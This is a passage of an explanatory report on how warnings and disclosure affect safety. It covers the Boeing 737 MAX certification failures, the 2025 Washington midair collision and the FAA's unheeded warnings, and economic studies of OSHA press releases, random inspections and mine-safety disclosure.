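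### Why it was missing from the manuals

Within hours of that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn of the stronger version until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. Even after the crash, Boeing maintained that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills a pilot needed.

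Boeing also had money at stake. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and in 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted a computer course that it expected to take about two hours. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX it delivered. Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees had already agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". That year managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed display, which would have let pilots check their instruments, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

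Boeing had evidence that pilots might need the training. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it could find no record of sharing them with the FAA, and that it had not been required to.

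### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The law allows the FAA to delegate much of the inspection of a new aircraft to the manufacturer, whose employees check the design on the FAA's behalf while still being paid by the company. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. Most aviation regulators do something similar, because it gives them more engineers than they could afford to hire. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' experts, but they do not write its conclusions.

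After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, accepted delegation in principle, provided the regulator supervises it properly (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). It found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists and that some of its engineers had little experience of key technical matters. The office knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

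Some of the authorised representatives saw the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought the system and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position, as happened on the Lion Air flight. Boeing engineers had therefore discussed both main features of the accident more than two years before it happened. The discussion stayed inside the company, so nobody outside it could correct the wrong answers.

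The House committee found no sign that the representatives had passed these concerns to the FAA, although at least four of them had known about the 10-second test. It accepted that staying silent did not always break a rule. Fear may explain some of the silence. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed instead to the survey's finding that 97% understood how to report such pressure, but people who know how to report it may still be afraid to.

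The same arrangement let a known defect go unreported. All MAX aircraft were supposed to have an alert that came on when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, less than a fifth of the fleet. An authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to customers but never sent it, and a manual it supplied to Lion Air a year later described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to deliver it in working order.

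### Between the crashes

Within about a week of the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators found that the aircraft's flight computers had received false angle-of-attack data. On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that such data could make the stabiliser push the nose down repeatedly, and telling crews to cut power to the stabiliser using an existing emergency procedure. The FAA made similar instructions compulsory the next day and warned that the aircraft could hit the ground. Neither document named MCAS, which the FAA had mentioned in a draft and then removed.

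Airlines asked for more information, and on 10 November Boeing sent them a message that described MCAS by name. Newspapers reported it within two days. On 27 November, Boeing officials met with the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said a fix might take about six weeks. The official also denied that a single failure could bring down the aircraft, arguing that a trained pilot was part of the system. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

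In early December the FAA calculated what would happen if Boeing never changed the software. It predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, which it took to be 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. That is roughly one crash every two years, even with the November instructions in force. The forecast depended heavily on one assumption, that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly:

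expected crashes = false activations × share of crews who fail to recover

If one crew in ten failed, the same number of false activations would cause about 150 crashes. By then two crews were known to have faced the problem in service. One had crashed, and the other had recovered with a third pilot's help. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they gave little support to one in 100.

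The assumption also affected how safe it seemed to wait. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for seven months add up to about 200 aircraft-years, which puts the chance of a crash before the repair at roughly 2%. If half of all crews failed, about one crash would be expected in those seven months.

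The FAA let the MAX keep flying. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, later told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast, and the agency would not tell them who else knew about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that, after an aircraft has had a fatal crash, the FAA tolerate less risk while it waits for a repair, perhaps only 10% to 25% of what it would normally accept.

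On 17 December Boeing told the FAA that it had not reassessed possible failures after strengthening MCAS, but maintained that this broke no rule. In January the FAA began its first detailed study of the system. A draft dated 8 February also found no violation, and the FAA never finished it. Six days later Bahrami and colleagues briefed two senior members of the House committee and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing proposed that pilots learn about MCAS by reading about it, the lowest level of training available. On 1 March the FAA warned that this might not be enough. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed nine days later. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft since the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387.

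Boeing's board also received a warning, about the factory rather than the software. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering quality, and advised halting production. By Pierson's account, when he pointed out that the military would stop work in such conditions, the executive replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired, wrote to the board on 19 February 2019 and got no answer. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into his concerns and added quality checks. Neither Pierson nor the House committee found that a production fault contributed to either crash, so acting on his warning might not have prevented them. But the FAA took months to interview him after the second crash, and did so only under pressure from Congress.

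### Would fuller disclosure have prevented the second crash?

Boeing and the FAA argued that they had told pilots enough. The November instructions described the symptoms and the remedy, and that remedy had worked on 28 October. Pilots already train for a stabiliser that moves on its own, and the procedure is the same whatever the cause. Stephen Dickson, who took charge of the FAA in 2019, explained that officials had removed the name MCAS because a term missing from the manuals might confuse a crew in an emergency. They wanted pilots to stop the movement without first diagnosing it. By March, airlines and anyone who followed aviation news had known about MCAS for four months.

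Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people work with machines, disagreed. Endsley told the House committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from the ones pilots had learned to recognise, and that the FAA's long list of possible warnings was too general for pilots to identify it. The FAA had also required no training on MCAS. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in four seconds, but the NTSB pointed out that this assumption did not allow for several alarms going off at once.

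An earlier case also gave reason to doubt that written instructions would be enough. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever a particular horn sounded. The horn later went off while an FAA inspector was riding with a major US airline's crew, and the pilots did not put on their masks. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which describes the incident, suggests having crews go over such a procedure before they fly.

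The Ethiopian crew seem to have known at least part of the remedy. Flight data indicate that they cut the power to the stabiliser but could not move it by hand, then restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had left the engines at takeoff power, and the stabiliser's hand wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases. Critics of the crew emphasise the speed, but the review panel found that the MAX training syllabus did not specifically cover how speed affects the force needed on the wheel. Telling the pilots more about MCAS might therefore not have saved them unless they had also practised the recovery.

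Telling other regulators might have done more, because they could ground the aircraft. China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded it after the second crash, before the FAA did on 13 March. They might have acted sooner if they had seen the December forecast. International rules made such information harder to share. Annex 13 forbids a country taking part in another's investigation from revealing the investigation's progress or findings without permission, so foreign regulators had to rely largely on the FAA's judgement. These rules protect the investigation but can delay a warning, and Indonesia's final report on the first crash was not published until October 2019, seven months after the second.

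The surest chance to prevent both crashes came before the first one. If the FAA had known about the stronger MCAS, its single sensor and the 10-second test, it could have demanded simulator training or a safer design. A design that tolerates a faulty sensor protects passengers even if the pilots haven't read the bulletin.

### The inquiries and the legal outcome

The FAA commissioned the technical review, one of the two main American inquiries, but Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led it, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. Democratic staff wrote the other, the House report, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and information from whistleblowers. Both concluded that the FAA had not understood MCAS, raised concerns about pressure on Boeing's authorised representatives, and agreed that an aircraft could satisfy the regulations and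 still be unsafe. The House report was harsher and accused Boeing of a culture of concealment. Boeing responded that it had cooperated fully and had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and pilots' manuals must describe it. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with these employees' work. It also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations. These measures address what Boeing failed to disclose, but the FAA still depends on the company's engineers to recognise which facts matter.

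In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and met certain conditions. Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only individual charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement.

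In 2025 the government reached a new agreement with Boeing that did not require a guilty plea. Boeing committed more than $1.1 billion to a fine, compensation for the families and safety improvements. The rejected plea deal would have put an independent monitor inside Boeing, but the new agreement let the company choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he did not believe dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it on that ground.

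## The 2025 Washington midair collision and warnings not acted on

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Many people already knew that helicopters and airliners were passing too close together near this airport, whereas Boeing had kept the weaknesses of MCAS largely to itself. Pilots had reported these close passes, radar had recorded them, and the airport's controllers had asked the FAA to move the helicopter route.

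### The collision

PSA Airlines was flying the jet from Wichita for American Airlines. Its crew was approaching runway 1 when the controller, who wanted more space between arrivals, asked them to circle to runway 33. That approach crossed Route 4, a helicopter route the FAA had charted along the river's east bank. Helicopters there were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet. The NTSB calculated in March 2025 that a helicopter at that height could pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet, or closer if the helicopter strayed from the shoreline or the jet came in low.

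The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters and jets apart, although most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed thought it had. Controllers relied instead on *visual separation*, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how this failed. The controller pointed out the jet to the helicopter crew when the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing it, but had probably picked out the wrong lights. The crew would have known that the jet was bound for a different runway if they had heard the word "circling", but it did not come through on their radio.

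Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots briefly pressed the transmit button at that moment, which blocked the instruction. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error within permitted tolerances, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's collision-avoidance system had announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact, but the announcement did not include where to look. The system gave no instruction to climb because its designers had set it to suppress such instructions below 900 feet.

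### The near misses on record

After the crash, the FAA and a data-sharing programme it runs with the industry gave investigators counts from several sources, all covering the area around the airport.

| Record | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 |
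| Instructions to climb or descend that a jet's collision-avoidance system gave because of a helicopter | 2021 – 2024 | 78 |
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of such close calls | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 |
| Reports of such close calls to ASRS, the confidential system at NASA | 1988 – 2024 | 33 |

These records overlap. The largest number is the hardest to interpret because the radar counts do not show whether a helicopter that passed within a nautical mile of a jet did so safely, with its pilot watching the jet. The 85 closest encounters are harder to dismiss. They happened about twice a month, or once in every 11,000 commercial takeoffs and landings, and the airliner was arriving in every case.

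Helicopters also flew too high. In the 13 months ending the day after the crash, 523 flights used the stretch of Route 4 that included the collision site, and 260 of them exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The FAA had the radar data to work this out before the crash but had not used them to do so.

Some of the warnings were public. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that an alarm had gone off on the approach because of a helicopter about 300 feet below, which the pilot never saw and the controller had not mentioned. The pilot asked for better separation between arriving jets and helicopters on the river. The FAA had its own public database of near midair collisions but stopped adding to it in 2021 because of a software change.

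### Why nobody acted

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had access to nearly all of these records. Its national analyses did not single out Washington, because they combined all the traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately. Counts of collision-avoidance instructions were also misleading. Jets near Washington received 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, but the Washington figure could not include encounters below 900 feet, where jets landing on runway 33 crossed Route 4.

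The FAA also had software that flagged risky encounters for its staff to review, including 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly looked for rule violations and classified none of these encounters as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years.

The other organisations knew less. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports but could not see the FAA's radar analyses. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, although Defense Department policy required it to. An Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for the monitoring. Army pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the airport, and until shortly before the crash their brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions. Helicopter operators generally did not learn when they had set off an alarm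 in an airliner. One operator that did find out changed its procedures, which suggests that telling the others would have been worthwhile.

Confidentiality also limited who could see the pattern. Airlines give the joint programme their pilots' reports and flight data on condition that it protects this material. Even the NTSB may request it only for particular airline accidents, and needs the programme's approval to obtain or publish it. Warren Randolph, acting director of the Board's aviation safety office, defended such protections in Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), saying organisations needed to know that sharing data would not lead to enforcement. That is a good reason to protect pilots who admit mistakes, but a much weaker one for withholding radar data, which the FAA collects whether or not anyone is candid.

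The airport's controllers had seen the risk years before the collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport and repeated the idea in later years. Members told investigators that senior management gave them little or no explanation for not adopting their proposals. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy left out the controllers when he blamed poor analysis. "The data was there," he said in WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route along Potomac* (2025), but nobody had analysed it effectively enough to see the risk.

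The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on helicopter charts, and the aircraft later collided at one of the hotspots controllers had identified. The FAA refused because hotspots concerned "ground or surface movement" and did not fit its specification for that type of chart. FAA rules required the agency to review helicopter charts every year, but it could produce no record of reviewing Washington's.

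Fear of reporting seems to have mattered less. A former quality specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility "look bad", and that she had faced retaliation for raising problems. But other controllers said they were comfortable using the confidential system, and they filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023.

The controllers had identified both the place and the remedy before anyone died there, so the danger was not apparent only in hindsight. Other busy airports presumably have alarming reports on file, and the FAA cannot redesign the airspace after each one, but this remedy was feasible. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing that part of Route 4 whenever jets were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from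 the charts altogether, nearly twelve years after the near miss that had led controllers to propose the same thing.

### The causes and the recommendations

The NTSB began its statement of probable cause with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes or data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The Board also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively. In the tower, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although enough staff were present to divide the work. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

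The Board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several were about using warnings better. The Board asked the FAA to:

- define a close encounter objectively and keep a public database of them;
- tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in a near miss;
- make sure that the annual reviews of helicopter charts take place;
- design helicopter routes with vertical separation from runway approaches.

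The NTSB asked the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data and find out why its pilots were not filing reports. It also asked the Transportation Department to appoint an independent panel to examine the Air Traffic Organization's safety culture. In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), Board chair Jennifer Homendy said that issuing a final report was "just the first step".

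### The FAA's answers

In September 2026 the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The Board uses this label if an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*), so the 11 were not necessarily outright refusals. The FAA told the Board that it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

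The main dispute is over ADS-B In. Most aircraft near busy airports must already broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB wants the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory. Homendy said it could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before.

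Both times come from simulations. With ADS-B In, the jet's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" about 40 seconds before the vaguer alert they received. The helicopter figure is for an app on tablets that its crew already had. Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low along the river, and their helmets could not receive the sound, so the crew would probably have missed that alert. The jet's crew might not have avoided the collision either, since airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, but they would have known where to look and had three times as long to do so. In another simulation, the NTSB tested a newer collision-avoidance system, modified to give instructions down to 300 feet, and found that it cut the risk of a near midair collision by more than 90%.

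The FAA has long resisted requiring ADS-B In, though Congress shares the responsibility. In 2007 the agency proposed requiring only ADS-B Out, saying nobody had shown that ADS-B In was necessary for safety and efficiency. The NTSB objected. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to start writing a rule requiring ADS-B In at the most congested airports by 2020. The FAA planned to finish the rule in 2022, but Congress cancelled the instruction in 2018. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB recommended the equipment for air tours and small charter operators. The FAA declined again on 6 November 2024, twelve weeks before the Washington collision, writing that its existing requirements "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety". Accepting that narrower recommendation would not have put the equipment in PSA's jet, but the rule Congress ordered in 2012 might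 have.

The FAA has since softened its position. At the NTSB's hearing on the collision, a senior official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In on new aircraft and wherever ADS-B Out is mandatory. In July 2026 its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Reuters that the FAA could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. As of mid-September, the agency had not told the NTSB whether it would write a rule. The Senate had unanimously passed a bill on the accident's causes, but in the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed under fast-track rules. The House had passed a different bill by 396 to 10.

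The recipients of an earlier NTSB recommendation responded differently. In 2015 controllers' mistakes contributed to two midair collisions, in South Carolina and California, that killed seven people. The NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers under federal contract to teach controllers about both accidents. All three companies did so, but the FAA replied that it already trained controllers to recognise and manage threats and errors, and that it did not intend to use the two accidents as examples. It also said that every current controller had completed this training by the end of 2017. The NTSB marked the FAA's response unacceptable in 2023. When investigators interviewed the Washington tower's controllers after the 2025 crash, none of them recognised the term "threat and error management" or the ideas behind it.

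### Reports that never appear

The NTSB adopted its report on the Washington collision two days before the first anniversary, within Annex 13's 12-month target. Many countries miss that target by a wide margin. Mark Searle, global safety director of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, said in November 2026 that final reports appear for only about half of the accidents investigated under the international rules. "I don't think 50% is acceptable," he said in Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), adding that the figure was not improving.

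Hassan Shahidi of Flight Safety Foundation said the usual explanation is a shortage of qualified investigators. Some cases are also politically sensitive, because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down deliberately. More money and training could fix the shortage, but a government may still not want to publish findings that embarrass it.

Some of the missing reports are only late. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. People following the inquiry expected a draft final report around October 2026, but India must let the other countries involved comment before approving it, and in November there was still no clear publication date. China had not published a final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash more than four years later. Until a report appears, airlines flying the same type of aircraft may not know whether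 they face the same hazard.

Publishing more reports would help the airlines and regulators that are ready to act on them, but it would have made little difference at Washington, where the FAA already had its controllers' proposals. The controllers' working group was informal, and nobody above the tower seems to have been required to analyse its proposals or justify rejecting them. The annual chart review was compulsory, but nobody appears to have checked that it took place. Even a public warning prevents nothing unless somebody has to analyse it and answer it. The FAA has to answer the NTSB. It doesn't have to agree, but each refusal goes on record, where Congress and the victims' families can challenge it.

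## Publicity and inspection in American workplaces

Air crashes are too rare to show reliably whether publicizing a failure makes others behave more safely. American workplaces offer better evidence because there are about eight million of them, and inspectors visit tens of thousands a year. Most inspectors work for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, or for its state counterparts. Economists can compare employers who faced publicity or an inspection with similar employers who did not.

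An accident inquiry usually combines expert examination with publicity, so it is hard to tell which of them improves safety. Three studies help to separate their effects. One measured the effect of press releases about violations, and another measured the effect of inspections. The third looked at mine owners who had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although those records were already public.

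### Press releases about the worst violators

In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about one inspection in a hundred led to penalties that large. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency for much of this period, called the policy "regulation by shaming". In April 2009, a region that already used the $40,000 cutoff fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275. According to the release, the plant was missing guardrails and used flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

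Matthew Johnson, an economist at Duke University, studied whether such stories changed conditions at other workplaces. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the neighbours of plants fined just above the cutoff with the neighbours of plants fined just below it, which economists call a *regression discontinuity* design. Comparing the neighbours of bad violators with all other workplaces would mislead, because dangerous workplaces may cluster together. A plant fined $41,000, however, is probably much like one fined $39,000, and which side of the cutoff it falls on depends partly on how strict its inspector was. Employers could not aim for a fine just below the cutoff, because OSHA had not announced it. Johnson (2017), an earlier draft, reported that fines did not bunch on either side and that the workplaces just above and just below had similar past records.

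OSHA did not follow its rule strictly. Some offices received the details too late to issue a release, and some publicised smaller fines because the hazard was unusual. In the final data, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson then examined later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, over the following three years. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near a violator just above the cutoff than near one just below it. Since the cutoff changed whether there was a release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of an actual release must be about four times as large:

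0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The comparison workplaces averaged 2.3 violations, so one press release reduced violations nearby by about 73%. That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, or from about a fifth of the average to all of it. The effect was weaker over a larger area, at about 30% for workplaces within 50 kilometres. In the draft, Johnson found no effect on employers in other sectors.

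The study's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%. The 2017 draft applied this finding to the five-kilometre circle, where there were about 20 inspections on average. Each workplace there improved at least twice as much as if OSHA had inspected it, so a release achieved at least as much as 40 inspections. The published figure probably covers a larger area. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) reported that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. On that basis, 210 inspections would correspond to about 280 workplaces (280 × 0.75 = 210).

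Every press release described what an inspector had found, and Johnson compared violators who were all inspected, some with publicity and some without. The figure of 210 inspections therefore does not show that publicity could replace inspections. The calculation also assumes that an inspection improves only the workplace inspected. If news of an ordinary inspection spreads to neighbouring workplaces and improves them too, the true figure is lower than 210. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* notes that there is little evidence on whether this happens. Johnson's comparison also reveals little about the effect of publicising minor faults, because it covers only employers fined around $40,000.

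The evidence on injuries is more limited. OSHA inspects after a death or an accident that puts three or more workers in hospital, so Johnson counted these inspections as a measure of serious accidents. In the draft, each group of workplaces near a violator just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer such inspections over three years than groups near a violator just below it, a reduction of nearly half. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25.

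### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often arrive after an accident or a complaint, and workplaces, like airlines, tend to improve after a bad spell even without an inspection. California's state safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for the same inspections but not chosen.

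Because the choice was random, the two groups should differ only by luck. Matching each inspected workplace with a similar one reduces these chance differences, such as one group having larger firms. The economists then compared how the two groups changed over time. They used single-plant firms, according to Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), which made it easier to connect a firm's sales or credit rating to the inspection. However, the results may not hold for a company with hundreds of sites.

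Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. Critics had warned that inspections destroy jobs, so the economists also looked at employment, wages, sales, credit ratings and whether firms stayed in business. They found no damage to any of these. A study of this size could miss a small job loss, which is why the economists wrote "no detectable" loss in their title.

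The same three economists later studied federal inspections that OSHA assigned at random. The workplaces were among the country's most hazardous outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation to which the economists reported. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, they found that inspected workplaces had 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. They also estimated that OSHA could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, for the same money, by choosing those where a visit would help most.

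Ling Li and Perry Singleton compared workplaces on either side of a cutoff, much as Johnson had, but found that inspections reduced only some kinds of injury and had no effect in later years. Inspections seem to prevent some injuries, but how long the benefit lasts is less certain.

### Mine records that were already public

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is mostly about banks, but one section covers mines. It requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, but the law put them in documents that investors read.

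Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) used this to isolate the effect of being noticed. They compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports, before and after the rule. The law professor Karen Woody summarises their results for 151 registered owners in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Compared with the other mines, the mines of registered owners received about 11% fewer citations per inspection hour and had 13% fewer injuries. Their productivity also declined, which suggests that the owners gave up some output to make work safer.

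An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that investors reacted when a company disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk. The company lost 0.39% of its market value on average. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, nearly a hundred times the fine that would trigger an OSHA press release.

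Before the law, the owners and the regulator knew about these violations, and anybody else could have found them. Investors could have pressured the owners, but most presumably never looked. Similarly, an airline pilot's warning about helicopters in Washington was in a public database nine months before the collision there. Disclosure seems to change behaviour only when it reaches somebody with both a reason to care and a way to make the organisation respond.

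The mine study is weaker than the California one in one respect, because the mines that had to disclose were not chosen at random. SEC-registered owners tend to be larger companies, so anything else that made large mining companies more careful after 2010 could look like an effect of the law.

### Did employers learn, or were they afraid?

A manager who reads about a missing guardrail at a neighbouring workplace may realise that their own workplace lacks one too. Another manager may have known for years and install the guardrail only for fear of similar coverage. Economists call the second response *deterrence*. The difference matters to the claim that open discussion prevents accidents, because managers who want to learn have a reason to share what went wrong, but fear of publicity gives them a reason to hide it.

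The mine owners are very unlikely to have learned anything about safety from publishing their own records, since they already knew what inspectors had cited them for. Pressure is a much more likely explanation.

Johnson tried to tell the two apart by looking at which violations became less common. If managers were using the news to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing, they should have fixed the violations their neighbour was fined for and ignored the rest. In the draft, the other violations fell further, and Johnson saw no sign of this kind of learning. The published figures are less clear. At workplaces near violators just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.22 fewer violations of each kind per visit. Violations of the rules the neighbour had broken were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25%, compared with 15% for the others. The difference is well within the margin of error,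 but some managers may have learned from the details in the news.

Differences in union strength provide stronger evidence that employers acted out of fear. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometres where unions were strong, but made no difference where they were weak. Johnson found the same split between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which let employees decline to pay dues to the union that represents them. Managers in places with weak unions can also read the news, so a difference in knowledge does not easily explain this. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid a costly response from their workers, who might demand safer conditions or higher pay, or leave. A union, like a worker safety committee, gives employees a way to act on what they read. However, places with strong unions differ from others in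 many ways, so this result is less secure than the main one.

Johnson's broad definition of a sector also makes learning a less likely explanation. It grouped all manufacturing together, so a foundry could count as a neighbour of a bakery. Both may need guardrails, but the foundry has little else to learn from the bakery's mistakes.

The California study cannot show whether inspections worked by teaching employers or by frightening them, because all 409 firms were exposed to both. An inspector tells the employer what is wrong and can also issue a fine and come back.

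Fear therefore probably explains most of what publicity achieved in these studies. It worked because the hazards were familiar and the remedies were already in the rulebook. Shaming can make an organisation do what it already knows it should, but somebody still has to discover the hazards that nobody understands. Fear would have helped the crew of TWA Flight 514 much less, because they already had every reason to avoid the mountain but misunderstood their clearance. It might have helped before the Washington collision, because the FAA's own controllers had already given it a workable remedy.

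### Hiding injuries

An obvious objection to publicity is that it rewards companies for hiding injuries. If a company loses investors or contracts when its injury count rises, the cheapest way to lower the count is to discourage workers from reporting. As with pilots' reports, a falling count can mean either safer work or less reporting. Aviation addresses this by offering immunity to those who report, but a worker who fears the boss may have no such protection.

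Some employers punish workers for reporting injuries. Investigators found that Union Pacific Railroad had wrongly dismissed an employee for reporting an injury and seeking medical care, according to OSHA news releases. The Labor Department also sued the US Postal Service, alleging that it had fired a Texas worker for reporting an injury. A dismissal can discourage many coworkers from reporting, but a few cases cannot show how common the practice is.

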